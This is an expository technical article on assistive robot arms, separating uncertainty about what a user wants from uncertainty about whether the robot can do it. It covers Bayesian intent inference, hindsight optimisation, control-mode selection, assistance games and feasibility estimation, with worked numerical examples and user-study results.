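# Uncertainty about human goals and uncertainty about feasibility in assistive and embodied agents

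## Two things an assistive robot may not know

An assistive robot does physical tasks, such as lifting a cup, guiding a fork or fetching a tissue, for or with someone who finds them difficult. It usually works from short requests or small joystick movements, in rooms that weren't designed for robots. Before it moves, it may be unsure what the person wants, whether it can do it, or both.

Suppose a person with limited arm movement says "bring me my drink" to a robot arm. A mug and a glass are on the table. The robot gives the mug a probability of 0.6 of being the drink the person means, and the glass 0.4. It can carry the mug safely with probability 0.95 and the glass with probability 0.5. (These are made-up numbers for an ordinary situation.)

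A robot asked to "bring me my drink" may not know which drink the person means or whether it can carry it. *Goal uncertainty* is the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants, including preferences the person has never stated. *Feasibility uncertainty* is its uncertainty about whether its policy can bring about a given outcome in the present scene. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The request is an *ambiguous request* because it fits several goals the robot could pursue, and it would be ambiguous even if the robot's arm worked perfectly.

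The 0.6 and the 0.4 add up to one because the person means exactly one of the drinks, so evidence for the mug is evidence against the glass. The 0.95 and the 0.5 needn't add up to one, because they are separate estimates of whether the robot can carry each drink, and a better gripper could raise both. Certainty about the goal doesn't make the carrying more likely to succeed. If the person now points at the glass, the 0.4 rises to nearly 1 and the 0.5 stays the same. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) criticizes systems that give the robot more authority as it becomes surer of the person's intent, because that rule takes the robot's skill for granted. The paper calls the result over-helping. *A General Arbitration Model for Robust Human-Robot Shared Control* (Li, Bowman and Zhang, 2020) had already made nearly the same distinction,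 between doubt about "which target" the person has in mind and doubt about the robot's execution, which it attributes to errors in sensing, control and hardware.

Goal uncertainty covers more than which object the user wants. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (2018) gives the example of a robot that knows to avoid obstacles but doesn't know whether its user minds it carrying coffee over a laptop. This is uncertainty about the goal, even if the arm can take that route.

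Uncertainty about what a robot is seeing can affect its estimates of both the user's goal and its own ability to achieve it. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), which is about how robots can show doubt through movement, points out that a robot may be physically capable of a task and still unsure what object it is looking at. Suppose the camera can't show whether the glass is full. An empty glass is less likely to be what the user means by "my drink", but it is also easier to carry, so the same doubt affects both estimates. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, Quartey (2026) warns of an extreme case in which a robot attaches a phrase to the wrong object, and that mistake then corrupts its reading of the task, the input to its skill and its record of the room. The parts of the system may then agree because they share the same error. Although goals and feasibility are separate questions, a robot shouldn't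 assume that its errors about them are independent.

### States, policies and beliefs

Researchers usually write the robot's problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a *state* s, which is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, such as the positions of the arm, the mug and the glass. The robot takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, with no need for the earlier history. A *reward* scores each step: positive for delivering the right drink, say, and negative for a spill. A good policy picks actions so that the expected sum of rewards is high. (Some authors minimise a cost instead, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

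In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the robot can't see the whole state, as it can in an MDP. It receives observations whose probabilities depend on the hidden parts of the state, and uses them to maintain a *belief*, a probability distribution over the things it cannot observe directly. The pair 0.6 and 0.4 is a belief about the person's goal. The robot's policy must therefore depend on the belief rather than the true state.

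The standard use of this machinery for assistive arms comes from *shared autonomy*, in which a person's input and the robot's own planning together control one robot. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, split the state into two parts, s = (x, g). The environment x holds things like the pose of the arm, and the robot sees it. The goal g is hidden. In their feeding experiment, g was the bite of food on the plate that the user wanted. The user makes an input u with a joystick, the robot adds its own action a, and the state changes by the rule

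T((x′, g) | (x, g), u, a) = T(x′ | x, u, a)

The g on the left is the same before and after, so the person's goal doesn't change during the task. There is no g on the right, so the goal doesn't affect the physics. Javdani and colleagues state that all the uncertainty in their model is about the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this line of work assumes a known set of candidate goals, a known model of how a person acts given a particular goal, and known transition probabilities T. It then proposes a version that relaxes those assumptions.

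Feasibility is part of T. If "run the carrying policy on the glass" is a single action, T can give it a 0.5 probability of ending with the glass in the person's hand and a 0.5 probability of ending with it on the floor. The model can therefore represent a known failure rate, but not a robot's uncertainty about that rate, because it assumes the robot knows T from the start. One fix is to add another hidden component to the state, s = (x, g, c), where c is how well the policy works with each object. The robot's belief then covers c as well as g, and the 0.5 for the glass becomes an average over the success rates the robot thinks possible.

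### What "cannot" can mean

A robot that reports "I cannot bring the glass" might be describing any of three situations, and they call for different responses.

The glass may be on a shelf thirty centimetres beyond the arm's reach. Asking for it is then an *infeasible request*, one that no policy could fulfil with this body in this scene, so more training won't help. Somebody has to move the glass or the arm, or the person has to accept something else.

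A robot may fail to pick up a glass that is within reach and that its gripper could hold, because it learned from demonstrations with mugs and every motion it produces goes for a handle that isn't there. This robot has an *incapable policy*, meaning one that fails at a task another policy on the same robot could do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents a system built around this case. The robot draws several candidate motions from its policy, predicts the outcome of each, compares the predictions with the instruction, and can answer "none of the above." If it does, it asks for an *intervention*, in which a person takes physical or remote control to correct its motion, and it later trains on the correction. Yuan and colleagues criticize earlier planners for being designed on the assumption that the underlying policy could execute whatever plan they picked.

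However, sampling from a policy shows only what that policy does. If every candidate motion fails, the task may be beyond the policy or beyond the arm, and more samples from the same policy won't show which. If a person takes the joystick and lifts the glass, the arm is capable of the task. If the person fails, that is much weaker evidence that the arm is incapable, because they may just be bad with a joystick.

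The glass in the running example is a third case. The robot's policy works half the time, so neither "can" nor "cannot" describes it accurately. How much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. If the grip slips while the glass is still on the table, the robot loses a few seconds and tries again. If failures are independent and harmless, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, compared with zero for an infeasible request. If a failure spills cold water in someone's lap, the robot may not get a second attempt.

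A few failures in a row are weak evidence about whether a robot is unable to do a task or only unreliable at it. A policy that succeeds half the time will fail every attempt in about one out of sixteen sets of four, and an observer can't distinguish those failures from the failures of a policy that never succeeds.

### Missing knowledge and chance

The distinction between uncertainty about goals and uncertainty about feasibility is easy to confuse with an older one in machine learning, between *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the older distinction with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Nobody can do better than even odds on heads or tails before a coin toss. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds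 on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they can look it up.

It is tempting to line the two divisions up, so that the goal is missing knowledge (the person knows it and the robot doesn't) and feasibility is chance (grips slip). But all four combinations occur:

| | Missing knowledge (epistemic) | Chance (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | The person means the glass and has said only "my drink". | The person likes both equally and will name whichever comes to mind when the arm starts to move. |
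| **Feasibility** | The robot has never lifted this glass and doesn't know how slippery it is. | After hundreds of carries with this glass, the grip still slips in half of them, with no pattern that anyone can find. |

"Goal" and "feasibility" describe what the robot is uncertain about, while "epistemic" and "aleatoric" describe whether more information would remove that uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) makes a similar point about language models, arguing that the source of an uncertainty and its reducibility are separate dimensions that the usual vocabulary conflates.

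Both cells in the bottom row of the table can produce an estimate of 0.5, so the robot can't tell from that number alone which situation it is in. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show this with coins. The probability of heads is 1/2 if a coin is certainly fair. It is also 1/2 if the coin's bias is completely unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, because the biases average to 1/2. The two situations differ in how the estimate changes after one practice carry. For a glass the robot has carried hundreds of times, the estimate stays at 0.5. For a glass it has never touched, the same averaging gives (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. A practice carry is therefore worth making with the new glass and close to pointless with the old one.

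Whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance also depends on what the robot can measure. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes of data that overlap when the learner sees one feature but can be separated when it sees a second. Similarly, if the robot gets a force sensor in its wrist, slips that looked random may turn out to depend on the weight of the water. Part of the aleatoric uncertainty has then become something the robot can learn, even though the glass hasn't changed.

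Some cases are arguable. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) classifies a robot's failure to recognise speech over temporary random noise as aleatoric. If a kettle drowns out the word "glass", chance caused the trouble, but the person still knows which drink they asked for and can say it again. The robot's remaining doubt about the drink is therefore epistemic by the test of whether information would help. It seems best to call the noise aleatoric and the remaining doubt epistemic. The robot should ask the person to repeat themselves under either classification.

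### Who holds the missing information

Whether new data reduces an uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with a small example. A fair coin flip sets a hidden bit. At one location, a learner can collect as many labels as it likes, but each label is a coin flip independent of the bit. At a second location, the label equals the bit. If the learner only collects data at the first location, its uncertainty about the second stays at exactly one bit, however many labels it collects. A single observation at the second location then removes that uncertainty.

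Young's proof is about prediction in general, but the drink example has much the same structure. The hidden bit corresponds to the drink the person wants, and the useless location corresponds to the robot's practice carries. A thousand practice carries will give the robot a precise estimate of its success rate with the glass, but its probabilities for the two drinks will stay at 0.6 and 0.4. One word from the person settles which drink they want without making the glass any easier to carry.

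A robot usually has to learn the goal from the person. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (2024), a robot sorts items into bins by a rule that only the human knows (vegetables in one, children's toys in another, miscellaneous orange things in a third). It can infer the rule or ask for help, and asking guarantees the correct action but bothers the person. People also can't always state a goal they know. Javdani and colleagues note that many goals lie on a continuum, such as where exactly to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and a user can't specify those precisely in words. The person lacks information too. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes users of assistive arms who can't see what the robot has inferred about their goal, so they keep steering after it has guessed correctly.

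To judge feasibility, the robot has to look at the scene and its own record to see whether the shelf is within reach, whether something is blocking the glass, and how its last twenty carries went. Li and colleagues estimate their robot's sensing and hardware errors directly, by trial and error. Quartey concludes that ambiguity about intent may call for a clarifying question, doubt about an action's effect for another observation, and an infeasible plan for a different skill or a different description of the problem. A single confidence score can hide which of these responses the robot needs.

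This division of knowledge has exceptions on both sides. Leusmann, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* that people are unsure of their own wishes and change their minds. An undecided person has no answer to give the robot yet, but a question may still be useful because it prompts them to choose. The person may also know things about feasibility that the robot doesn't, such as that the glass is full to the brim or that the arm dropped one just like it last week. Someone who remembers the drop may ask for the mug for that reason, in which case the robot's record with glasses does carry some information about what the person wants.

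## How a robot infers what a person wants

Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick gives evidence about their goal with every push, usually without meaning to. If a glass is on the right and a mug is on the left, a push to the right suggests that the person wants the glass, because it would be a wasteful way to reach the mug. Most robots that infer goals from steering use Bayes' rule. It combines a *prior*, which is the robot's probability for each goal before the push, with a *likelihood*, which is the probability that a person with a given goal would push that way.

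### Learning from one push

The likelihood comes from a model of how people steer. The usual model treats the person as noisily rational: they mostly choose efficient inputs, and an input becomes exponentially less likely the more it costs them. With x, g and u as before (what the robot sees, the goal and the person's input),

p(u | x, g) ∝ exp(−extra cost of u when the goal is g)

where the extra cost is the difference between u and the best input available. After seeing u, the robot multiplies its old belief b(g) by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

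b′(g) = b(g) p(u | x, g) / Σ_h b(h) p(u | x, h)

The sum runs over every candidate goal h.

A robot might start with a belief of 0.6 that a person wants the mug on the left and 0.4 that they want the glass on the right. The person can push the joystick only left or right, and pushing away from the object they want gives 2 units less reward than pushing toward it. Someone who wants the glass then pushes right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and someone who wants the mug pushes right with probability 0.12. After a push to the right, the weights are 0.4 × 0.88 = 0.352 for the glass and 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 for the mug, so the probability that the person wants the glass rises to 0.352/0.424 = 0.83. A second push to the right raises it to 0.97, and a push to the left after that returns it to 0.83.

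The result in this example depends heavily on the 2-unit penalty for a wrong push. If the penalty is only 0.5 units, which describes someone whose steering is much noisier, the first push to the right raises the probability that the person wants the glass from 0.4 to just 0.52. A robot has to know roughly how well its user steers to decide how much to learn from a push.

Javdani and colleagues use this model with a simple, hand-written cost function. Each step has a constant cost while the arm is far from an object and a lower cost as it gets close, so the robot treats holding the arm near an object as a sign that the user wants it. They count only the user's inputs as evidence, not the robot's own motion. Otherwise, a robot that had helped move the arm towards the mug could mistake that movement for the user's and become more confident in its existing guess.

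### Helping before the goal is clear

The goal is the only hidden part of the state in the shared-autonomy POMDP, so this update is all the robot needs to maintain its belief. The robot must still choose how to act when it assigns probability 0.6 to one goal and 0.4 to another.

Many systems predict first and assist afterwards. They wait until one goal is probable enough, say above 0.8, and then help the person reach it. At 0.6 such a system does nothing, even if some movement would help with both drinks. Suppose the remaining costs, in seconds of work, are these:

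| Robot's next move | Cost if the person wants the mug | Cost if the person wants the glass | Expected cost at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Head straight for the mug | 7 | 11 | 8.6 |
| Go forward, between the two | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Moving forward is the best choice here, although it is not the fastest route to either drink. Heading straight for the mug becomes better once the probability that the person wants the mug exceeds 0.75.

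*Hindsight optimisation* makes this calculation at every step. The exact POMDP solution would find the one policy π with the lowest expected cost while the robot is still learning the goal:

V*(b) = min_π E_g[cost of π when the goal is g]

With continuous positions and movements, nobody can generally compute this. Hindsight optimisation swaps the minimum and the expectation:

V_HS(b) = E_g[min_π cost of π when the goal is g]

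The robot then picks the action a that minimises Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a), where Q_g is the cost of taking a now and acting optimally for goal g from then on. Javdani and colleagues could compute this 50 times a second for their cost function.

The swap amounts to assuming that the robot will learn the goal right after its next move. This is optimistic, so V_HS is never higher than the true cost V*. It also gives the robot no reason to seek information, since the robot always expects to know the goal in a moment. Javdani and colleagues accept this because they assume the user keeps steering, which supplies information anyway. The method also provides no help when no single movement helps with several goals. If the hand is directly between two equally likely objects, the robot doesn't assist until the person shows a preference for one.

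In their first user study, ten people with robotics experience picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, using both hindsight optimisation and a predict-then-act system that took more control as it became more confident. Hindsight optimisation was faster (p = 0.006) and needed less joystick movement (p = 0.021), but participants felt more in control with predict-then-act (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (predict-then-act) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), which wasn't a statistically significant preference with ten people. One participant disliked the feeling that hindsight optimisation had "a mind of its own".

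The second study used a harder task. Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. A Kinova Mico, a commercial assistive arm, held the fork, and the joystick controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, predict-then-act, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy.

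The predict-then-act system took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold, while people using hindsight optimisation finished the whole alignment in an average of 18.5 seconds. By the time the predict-then-act system started to help, people had usually done the tedious part, turning the fork to face downwards. Its success rate, completion time and number of mode switches weren't significantly different from direct control. Hindsight optimisation took less time and joystick movement than the predict-then-act system (both p < 0.001), and its higher success rate was only just significant (p = 0.0498). This time people ranked hindsight optimisation higher (p = 0.006), though they again felt less in control of it.

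Full autonomy was the fastest of the four, but the algorithm chose the bite, so its speed is weak evidence of how quickly a robot can give people what they want. One participant complained that it ignored "the marshmallow I wanted". On average, people ranked direct control above full autonomy, but the difference was not significant.

In the feeding study, people's sense of control fell with each step towards more autonomy. Whether they minded seems to have depended on how much work the help saved them. The grasping task needed little rotation, so the help saved only a few seconds of fairly easy steering. In the feeding task, it spared them the hardest part. Javdani and colleagues offer roughly this explanation and acknowledge that the two experiments differed in other ways. Someone who finds every mode switch exhausting has more to gain from the help than an able-bodied volunteer, but may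 also care more about keeping control.

In the feeding study, the camera sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite. When people tried to correct the fork, hindsight optimisation kept moving it back to the wrong spot. This could happen even when the robot had correctly inferred which bite the person wanted, because its model does not account for errors in the bite's position.

Hindsight optimisation isn't always faster, either. In a third study, with 28 participants, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, so the robot inferred the person's goal in order to stay away from it. With hindsight optimisation, the robot's hand never came within 8 centimetres of the person's. With a predict-then-act planner, it was that close 0.44% of the time. But the job took 65.9 seconds with hindsight optimisation, compared with 60.6 with the predict-then-act planner, because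 continual replanning slowed the robot down.

### Choosing a more informative input

Waiting for information is reasonable when ordinary steering reveals a lot, but many people with severe motor impairments can't use a full joystick. They may use a head array, a set of switches in a headrest, or a sip-and-puff device, operated by breathing through a straw. These interfaces move an arm in only one or a few directions at a time, so the person has to switch between *control modes* to move it in the others. If the mug and glass are equally far ahead and the arm is in forward-and-back mode, someone who wants either drink pushes forward, so the robot learns nothing about which one they want. In left-and-right mode, a first push toward the glass could raise the robot's probability that the person wants it from 0.4 to 0.83.

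Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, built an algorithm that picks the control mode for the person, so that the person's goal is easier to infer from their motion. In an earlier paper, *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, they called this idea "inverse legibility", the reverse of legible robot motion, which helps a person infer the robot's goal.

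The algorithm simulates a push in both directions along each axis k that the robot can move in. It predicts the robot's belief shortly after the push and again some time later, then gives the axis a score:

D_k = w (Γ_k × Λ_k × Ω_k) + (1 − w) Υ_k

Γ_k is the largest goal probability after the push. Λ_k is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals, and Ω_k is the difference between the two highest probabilities. Υ_k measures how quickly the probabilities would keep diverging if the push continued. Gopinath and Argall set w to 0.5 by trial. The algorithm switches to the mode whose axes have the highest total score.

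Eight people tried the algorithm on a robot arm, pressing a button whenever they wanted it to choose a mode. With the head array, they needed fewer button presses overall. With a joystick, requests for help used up the presses they saved on mode switches. Completion times didn't differ significantly. The success rate was 92.5% with the algorithm available and 97.9% without it, and nearly all the failures came in the harder task of pouring out a cup and putting it down. The robot's average share of control, which should rise with its confidence in the goal, was 0.27 with the algorithm and 0.25 without, also not a significant difference. So the pilot shows that the algorithm reduced effort with the head array, the more limited interface, but gives little evidence that better inference was the reason.

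Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, replaced the hand-built score with *mutual information*, the amount that the next input should tell the robot about the goal:

I = Σ_g b(g) Σ_u p(u | x, g) log [p(u | x, g) / p(u | x)]

Here p(u | x) is the probability of the input averaged over the goals. In the drink example, the robot gives the two goals probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so it has 0.97 bits of uncertainty. An input in left-and-right mode should remove 0.46 bits on average, and one in forward-and-back mode removes none.

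In this version, the robot can also move the arm, taking turns with the person. When the robot is too unsure of the goal, it uses its turn to choose a nearby position and mode from which the person's next input would be most informative. This choice includes a penalty for straying from the likely goals. Otherwise, the robot moves the arm towards the likeliest goal.

Nine people tested the system by steering a simulated point on a screen with a sip-and-puff device. They switched modes less, took fewer turns and spent less time steering than with a robot that always moved towards the most likely goal. Success rates were similar, at 93% and 90%, and scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly. Participants rated the new system better at working out their goal but the other robot more effective at helping them reach it. This may well be because a sideways nudge looks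 like a mistake to someone who can't see the reason for it.

Javdani and colleagues had counted it as an advantage that their method doesn't move the arm to learn more about what the user wants, citing evidence that people get frustrated when a system treats them as an oracle to consult. Both groups could be right about their own users. Moving the arm to learn more wastes time if an ordinary push already reveals a lot, but someone who can only sip or puff may benefit even if the arm takes an odd detour.

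### When the person steers for the robot's benefit

Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that the user steers as if the robot weren't there, but real users know that it is watching and may exaggerate a movement to make their goal obvious. AI alignment researchers study this in a more general setting called an *assistance game*, in which an AI system has to learn what a person wants while acting on their behalf.

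*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the standard definition of this problem. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ, but both start out knowing how likely each value is. Because they share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning, without the designer adding a bonus for either.

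For the arm, θ is the drink the person wants. Suppose the person can now push the stick in any direction, and the robot expects people who want the glass to signal this by going right at once. It gives them only a 0.1 chance of pushing forward first and gives people who want the mug a 0.5 chance. A forward push, which previously gave the robot no information, now raises the probability of the mug from 0.6 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.04) = 0.88. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's update in an assistance game depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else. If the person isn't following the policy the robot expects, the update can mislead it. For example, if someone who wants the glass happens to push forward first, the robot will wrongly infer that they probably want the mug.

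*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that assistance games reduce to POMDPs, but these POMDPs are enormous because each "action" includes a complete plan for the human that assigns an input to every possible goal. With four inputs and two drinks there are 4² = 16 such plans, and with twenty objects there are more than a trillion. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows the goal to remove this exponential factor. Their method also does not require the human to be perfectly rational. In the larger games they could then solve, the human teaches and the robot interprets the teaching correctly, which benefits the human. However, these humans are computed strategies, so the result shows that teaching helps when both sides expect it, but not how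 often real users teach.

Most of these games allowed only a few possible reward functions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) introduced a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, in which an assistant in the video game Minecraft helps a player build a structure that only the player has in mind. No program can update the probability of that many goals one at a time. As in every game of this form, the human still knows exactly what they want, so the model does not cover people who are undecided.

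### Goals that aren't on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals the robot has listed. Suppose the person wants a napkin behind the arm and pulls the stick back, but the robot is considering only the mug and the glass. Someone who wants the mug would pull back with probability 0.02, say, and someone who wants the glass with probability 0.05. Neither goal explains the movement well, but the glass explains it better, so its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.625. If the person keeps pulling back, the robot will become almost certain, wrongly, that they want the glass.

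One partial remedy is to add "something else" to the list of goals. If it has a prior of 0.1, the priors for the mug and the glass fall to 0.54 and 0.36. The robot assumes that someone with an unlisted goal chooses each of four directions with probability 0.25. The probability of "something else" then rises to 0.46 after one pull backwards and 0.85 after two. The robot now has reason to stop helping with the drinks, but it still can't tell that the person wants the napkin. The remedy also works less well for unsteady users, because inputs that look random fit "something else" well even when the person wants the mug.

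More recent systems try to avoid a fixed list of goals. A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, so it can describe a goal that nobody entered in advance. *Casper* (2025) uses VLMs to infer intentions in assistive teleoperation. *I See What You Want* (2026) uses video of a person steering a robot to infer both what they are doing at the moment and the larger task it belongs to. The training and test data contain 6,600 episodes with labels for both. The system passes its description of the task to a *vision-language-action* (VLA) model, which turns images and an instruction into robot motion, and the robot continues what the person started. People spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o inferred the task, and 39.8% less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. These results show that better inference saves time, but they don't measure how much time the system saves over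 steering by hand. A robot that needs to weigh possible goals by their probabilities has to get those probabilities from another source, such as a language model's scores for the candidate plans, because a description in words doesn't provide them.

The person can also say what they want. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user gives a spoken command, a VLA model does the reaching, and the system asks the user to step in for the delicate contact at the end. Speech removes much of the guesswork for people who can speak clearly, although "my drink" would still be ambiguous. Choosing with buttons can also exclude people. *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving* gives the example of someone with multiple sclerosis, who may have great difficulty reaching and pressing the button they want on a panel.

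### Unwilling or unable

A robot can learn little about what that person wants from their not pressing a button, and the commands they do send may not be the ones they meant. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* describes *mode errors*, in which someone gives the correct command while the interface is in the wrong mode. A person may mean to move the hand towards the mug but send it upwards instead, and a robot that assumes the input was intended could conclude that they want something from the shelf.

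Gopinath and colleagues build such slips into the likelihood. In their model, the person wants the arm to make a movement a, intends a physical action φ_i at the interface, such as a soft puff, and the sensor measures an action φ_m. The likelihood sums over everything that could have led to the measurement:

p(φ_m | x, g) = Σ_a Σ_φ_i p(φ_m | φ_i) p(φ_i | a) p(a | x, g)

The middle factor covers someone who misremembers which puff does what. The first covers motor noise, worn equipment and limits on what the person can physically do. The researchers estimated both beforehand by asking each participant to choose the right physical action for a movement, then to perform physical actions on request. These corrections can be large. If the drink user's left and right are reversed 30% of the time, one measured push to the right raises the probability that they want the glass from 0.4 to 0.56, compared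 with 0.83 for someone whose commands always arrive intact.

The absence of a command is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot thinks a person is equally likely to want to go left or right. A person who wants to go left and can steer left has a 0.1 probability of not doing so in a given period. A person who wants to go left but can't steer left never gives a left input, and neither does a person who wants to go right. The robot receives no left input during the period.

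If the robot is sure that the person is able, the probability that they want left falls from 0.5 to

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.09.

If it thinks they are able with probability one half, then someone who wants left would give no left input with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55, and the answer is

0.5 × 0.55 / (0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35.

Both calculations involve the same person and the same evidence. The first robot can be badly wrong because it mistakes an inability for a preference and is then fairly confident in that conclusion.

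The difference grows as the robots wait. If an able person's lapses are independent, a second period without a left input lowers the first robot's probability that the person wants left to 0.01. The second robot's probability falls only to 0.34 and never drops below one third, however long it waits, because an unable person who wants left looks exactly like a person who wants right. After the first period, the second robot's probability that the person can't steer left also rises from 0.5 to 0.65. If the person does want left, the chance that they are unable is 0.91.

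Waiting longer won't reveal whether the person doesn't want to choose left or can't push left, so the robot needs evidence about ability that doesn't depend on the goal. It could ask the person to push left when the push has no effect on the task, much as Gopinath and colleagues did in their calibration. If the person pushes left, later silence is stronger evidence that they don't want that option. If the person doesn't push, the robot should offer another way to choose left, such as a word or a different switch. The result may not hold for long, since a person who can push left in the morning may be too tired by evening.

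A robot can also draw no conclusion when a person gives no input. In the method that Gopinath and Argall proposed in 2020, the robot's belief drifts back towards equal probabilities during these periods, because fatigue, impairment and pauses to switch modes all interrupt steering. This keeps the robot from reading too much into a lack of input from people who can't steer left, but it also ignores a real clue from people who can. In 500 simulated trials, the method inferred the right goal 87.46% of the time, compared with 87.43% for an ordinary Bayesian update. But the researchers excluded periods without input when they calculated accuracy, so the comparison doesn't test how the method handles them.

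Human infants make a related distinction before they can talk. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) had an adult hand toys to infants and sometimes fail to complete the handover, either because she was unwilling (for example, she was teasing the child) or because she was unable (for example, she dropped the toy by accident). Infants aged 9, 12 and 18 months reacted with more impatience, such as reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling, while six-month-olds showed no difference. The infants didn't get the toy in either case, so the older ones must have been responding to how the handover failed.

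A robot could look for the same kind of clue. A joystick that moves a few millimetres left and falls back suggests that the person is trying to push it, while a joystick at rest gives no such sign. If the person uses a switch that registers only full presses, the robot can't tell a partial press from no press at all.

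## How a robot estimates whether it can do the task

A robot that knows someone wants a glass must still judge whether it can carry the glass. It can check the request against a model of its arm and the room, learn from past attempts, measure how much its policy's proposed actions vary, simulate the attempt, or start moving and monitor for problems. These methods produce different kinds of numbers, several of which are easily mistaken for probabilities of success.

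### What repeated trials show

With s for the present state, g for the goal, π for the policy and T for the transition probabilities, the chance of success is

P(success | s, g, π, T) = Σ_ξ 1[ξ achieves g] Π_t π(a_t | s_t, g) T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here ξ is a possible sequence of states and actions that starts from s. The term 1[ξ achieves g] equals 1 if the sequence achieves the goal and 0 if it doesn't, and the product is the probability of that sequence. The sum is the total probability of all the sequences that succeed. It is zero for every policy π if the request is infeasible, whereas if the policy is incapable, the sum is zero or close to it but a different π would raise it.

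The robot doesn't know T exactly, so it has to average over the physics that its past data D leave possible:

P(success | s, g, π, D) = ∫ P(success | s, g, π, T) p(T | D) dT

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real arm. The simplest shortcut is to ignore the physics and count successes.

Suppose a robot repeatedly grasps the same glass from roughly the same position. Before the first grasp, the robot treats every success rate c from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This uniform prior is the distribution Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. After 8 successes in 10 grasps, the robot's belief about c is Beta(9, 3), which has a mean of 9/(9 + 3) = 0.75. The mean is a little below 8/10 because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure.

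After ten grasps, the robot is still very uncertain about its chance of success, with 95% of the probability between 0.48 and 0.94. After 80 successes in 100 grasps, the mean is 0.79 and the range narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87. More trials would narrow it further, but the glass would still slip about one time in five.

The width of the range matters most when a failure is serious. Suppose a carer will let the robot handle hot drinks only if its success rate is above 0.9. With the uniform prior, the probability that the rate is that high is only 9% after 8 successes in 10 attempts. The robot would need 28 successes in 28 attempts to be 95% sure that its rate is above 0.9.

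Counting also assumes that the trials are alike. Perhaps five of the ten grasps were of a dry glass and all succeeded, while the other five were of a wet glass and only three succeeded. Separate counts then give 6/7 = 0.86 for dry glasses and 4/7 = 0.57 for wet ones, so the combined estimate of 0.75 is wrong for both. But a robot that keeps a separate count for every glass, position and wetness will have no trials in most categories. Retraining causes a similar problem, because the old grasps came from a policy that the robot no longer uses.

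### Preconditions and formal checks

A robot can prove that some requests are infeasible without running any trials. If the links of its arm add up to 90 centimetres and the glass is 120 centimetres from the arm's fixed base, no combination of joint angles will bring the hand to the glass, so no policy can succeed.

Planners extend this kind of check to whole tasks. They describe each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold before the action, and its *effects*, which hold afterwards. In an example from Quartey, a robot fetching a book can pick it up only if the gripper is free and the book is within reach, and the effect is that the robot holds the book. Given a list of facts about the scene, a list of actions and a goal, the planner searches for a sequence in which each action makes the next one possible. It returns either a plan or a finding that no plan exists.

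A formal check can also cover requirements that apply throughout the task. Suppose someone asks a wheeled robot to bring a glass to the sofa, keep it upright and stay off the rug, but the rug surrounds the sofa. When the planner finds no solution, it can drop the requirements one at a time and search again. It finds a plan after dropping "stay off the rug" but not after dropping "keep the glass upright". The robot can then explain that it can't reach the sofa without crossing the rug, which is far more useful to the person than a low score. Some formal methods also distinguish requirements that contradict each other from requirements that the robot can meet only under conditions it doesn't control, such as a door staying open.

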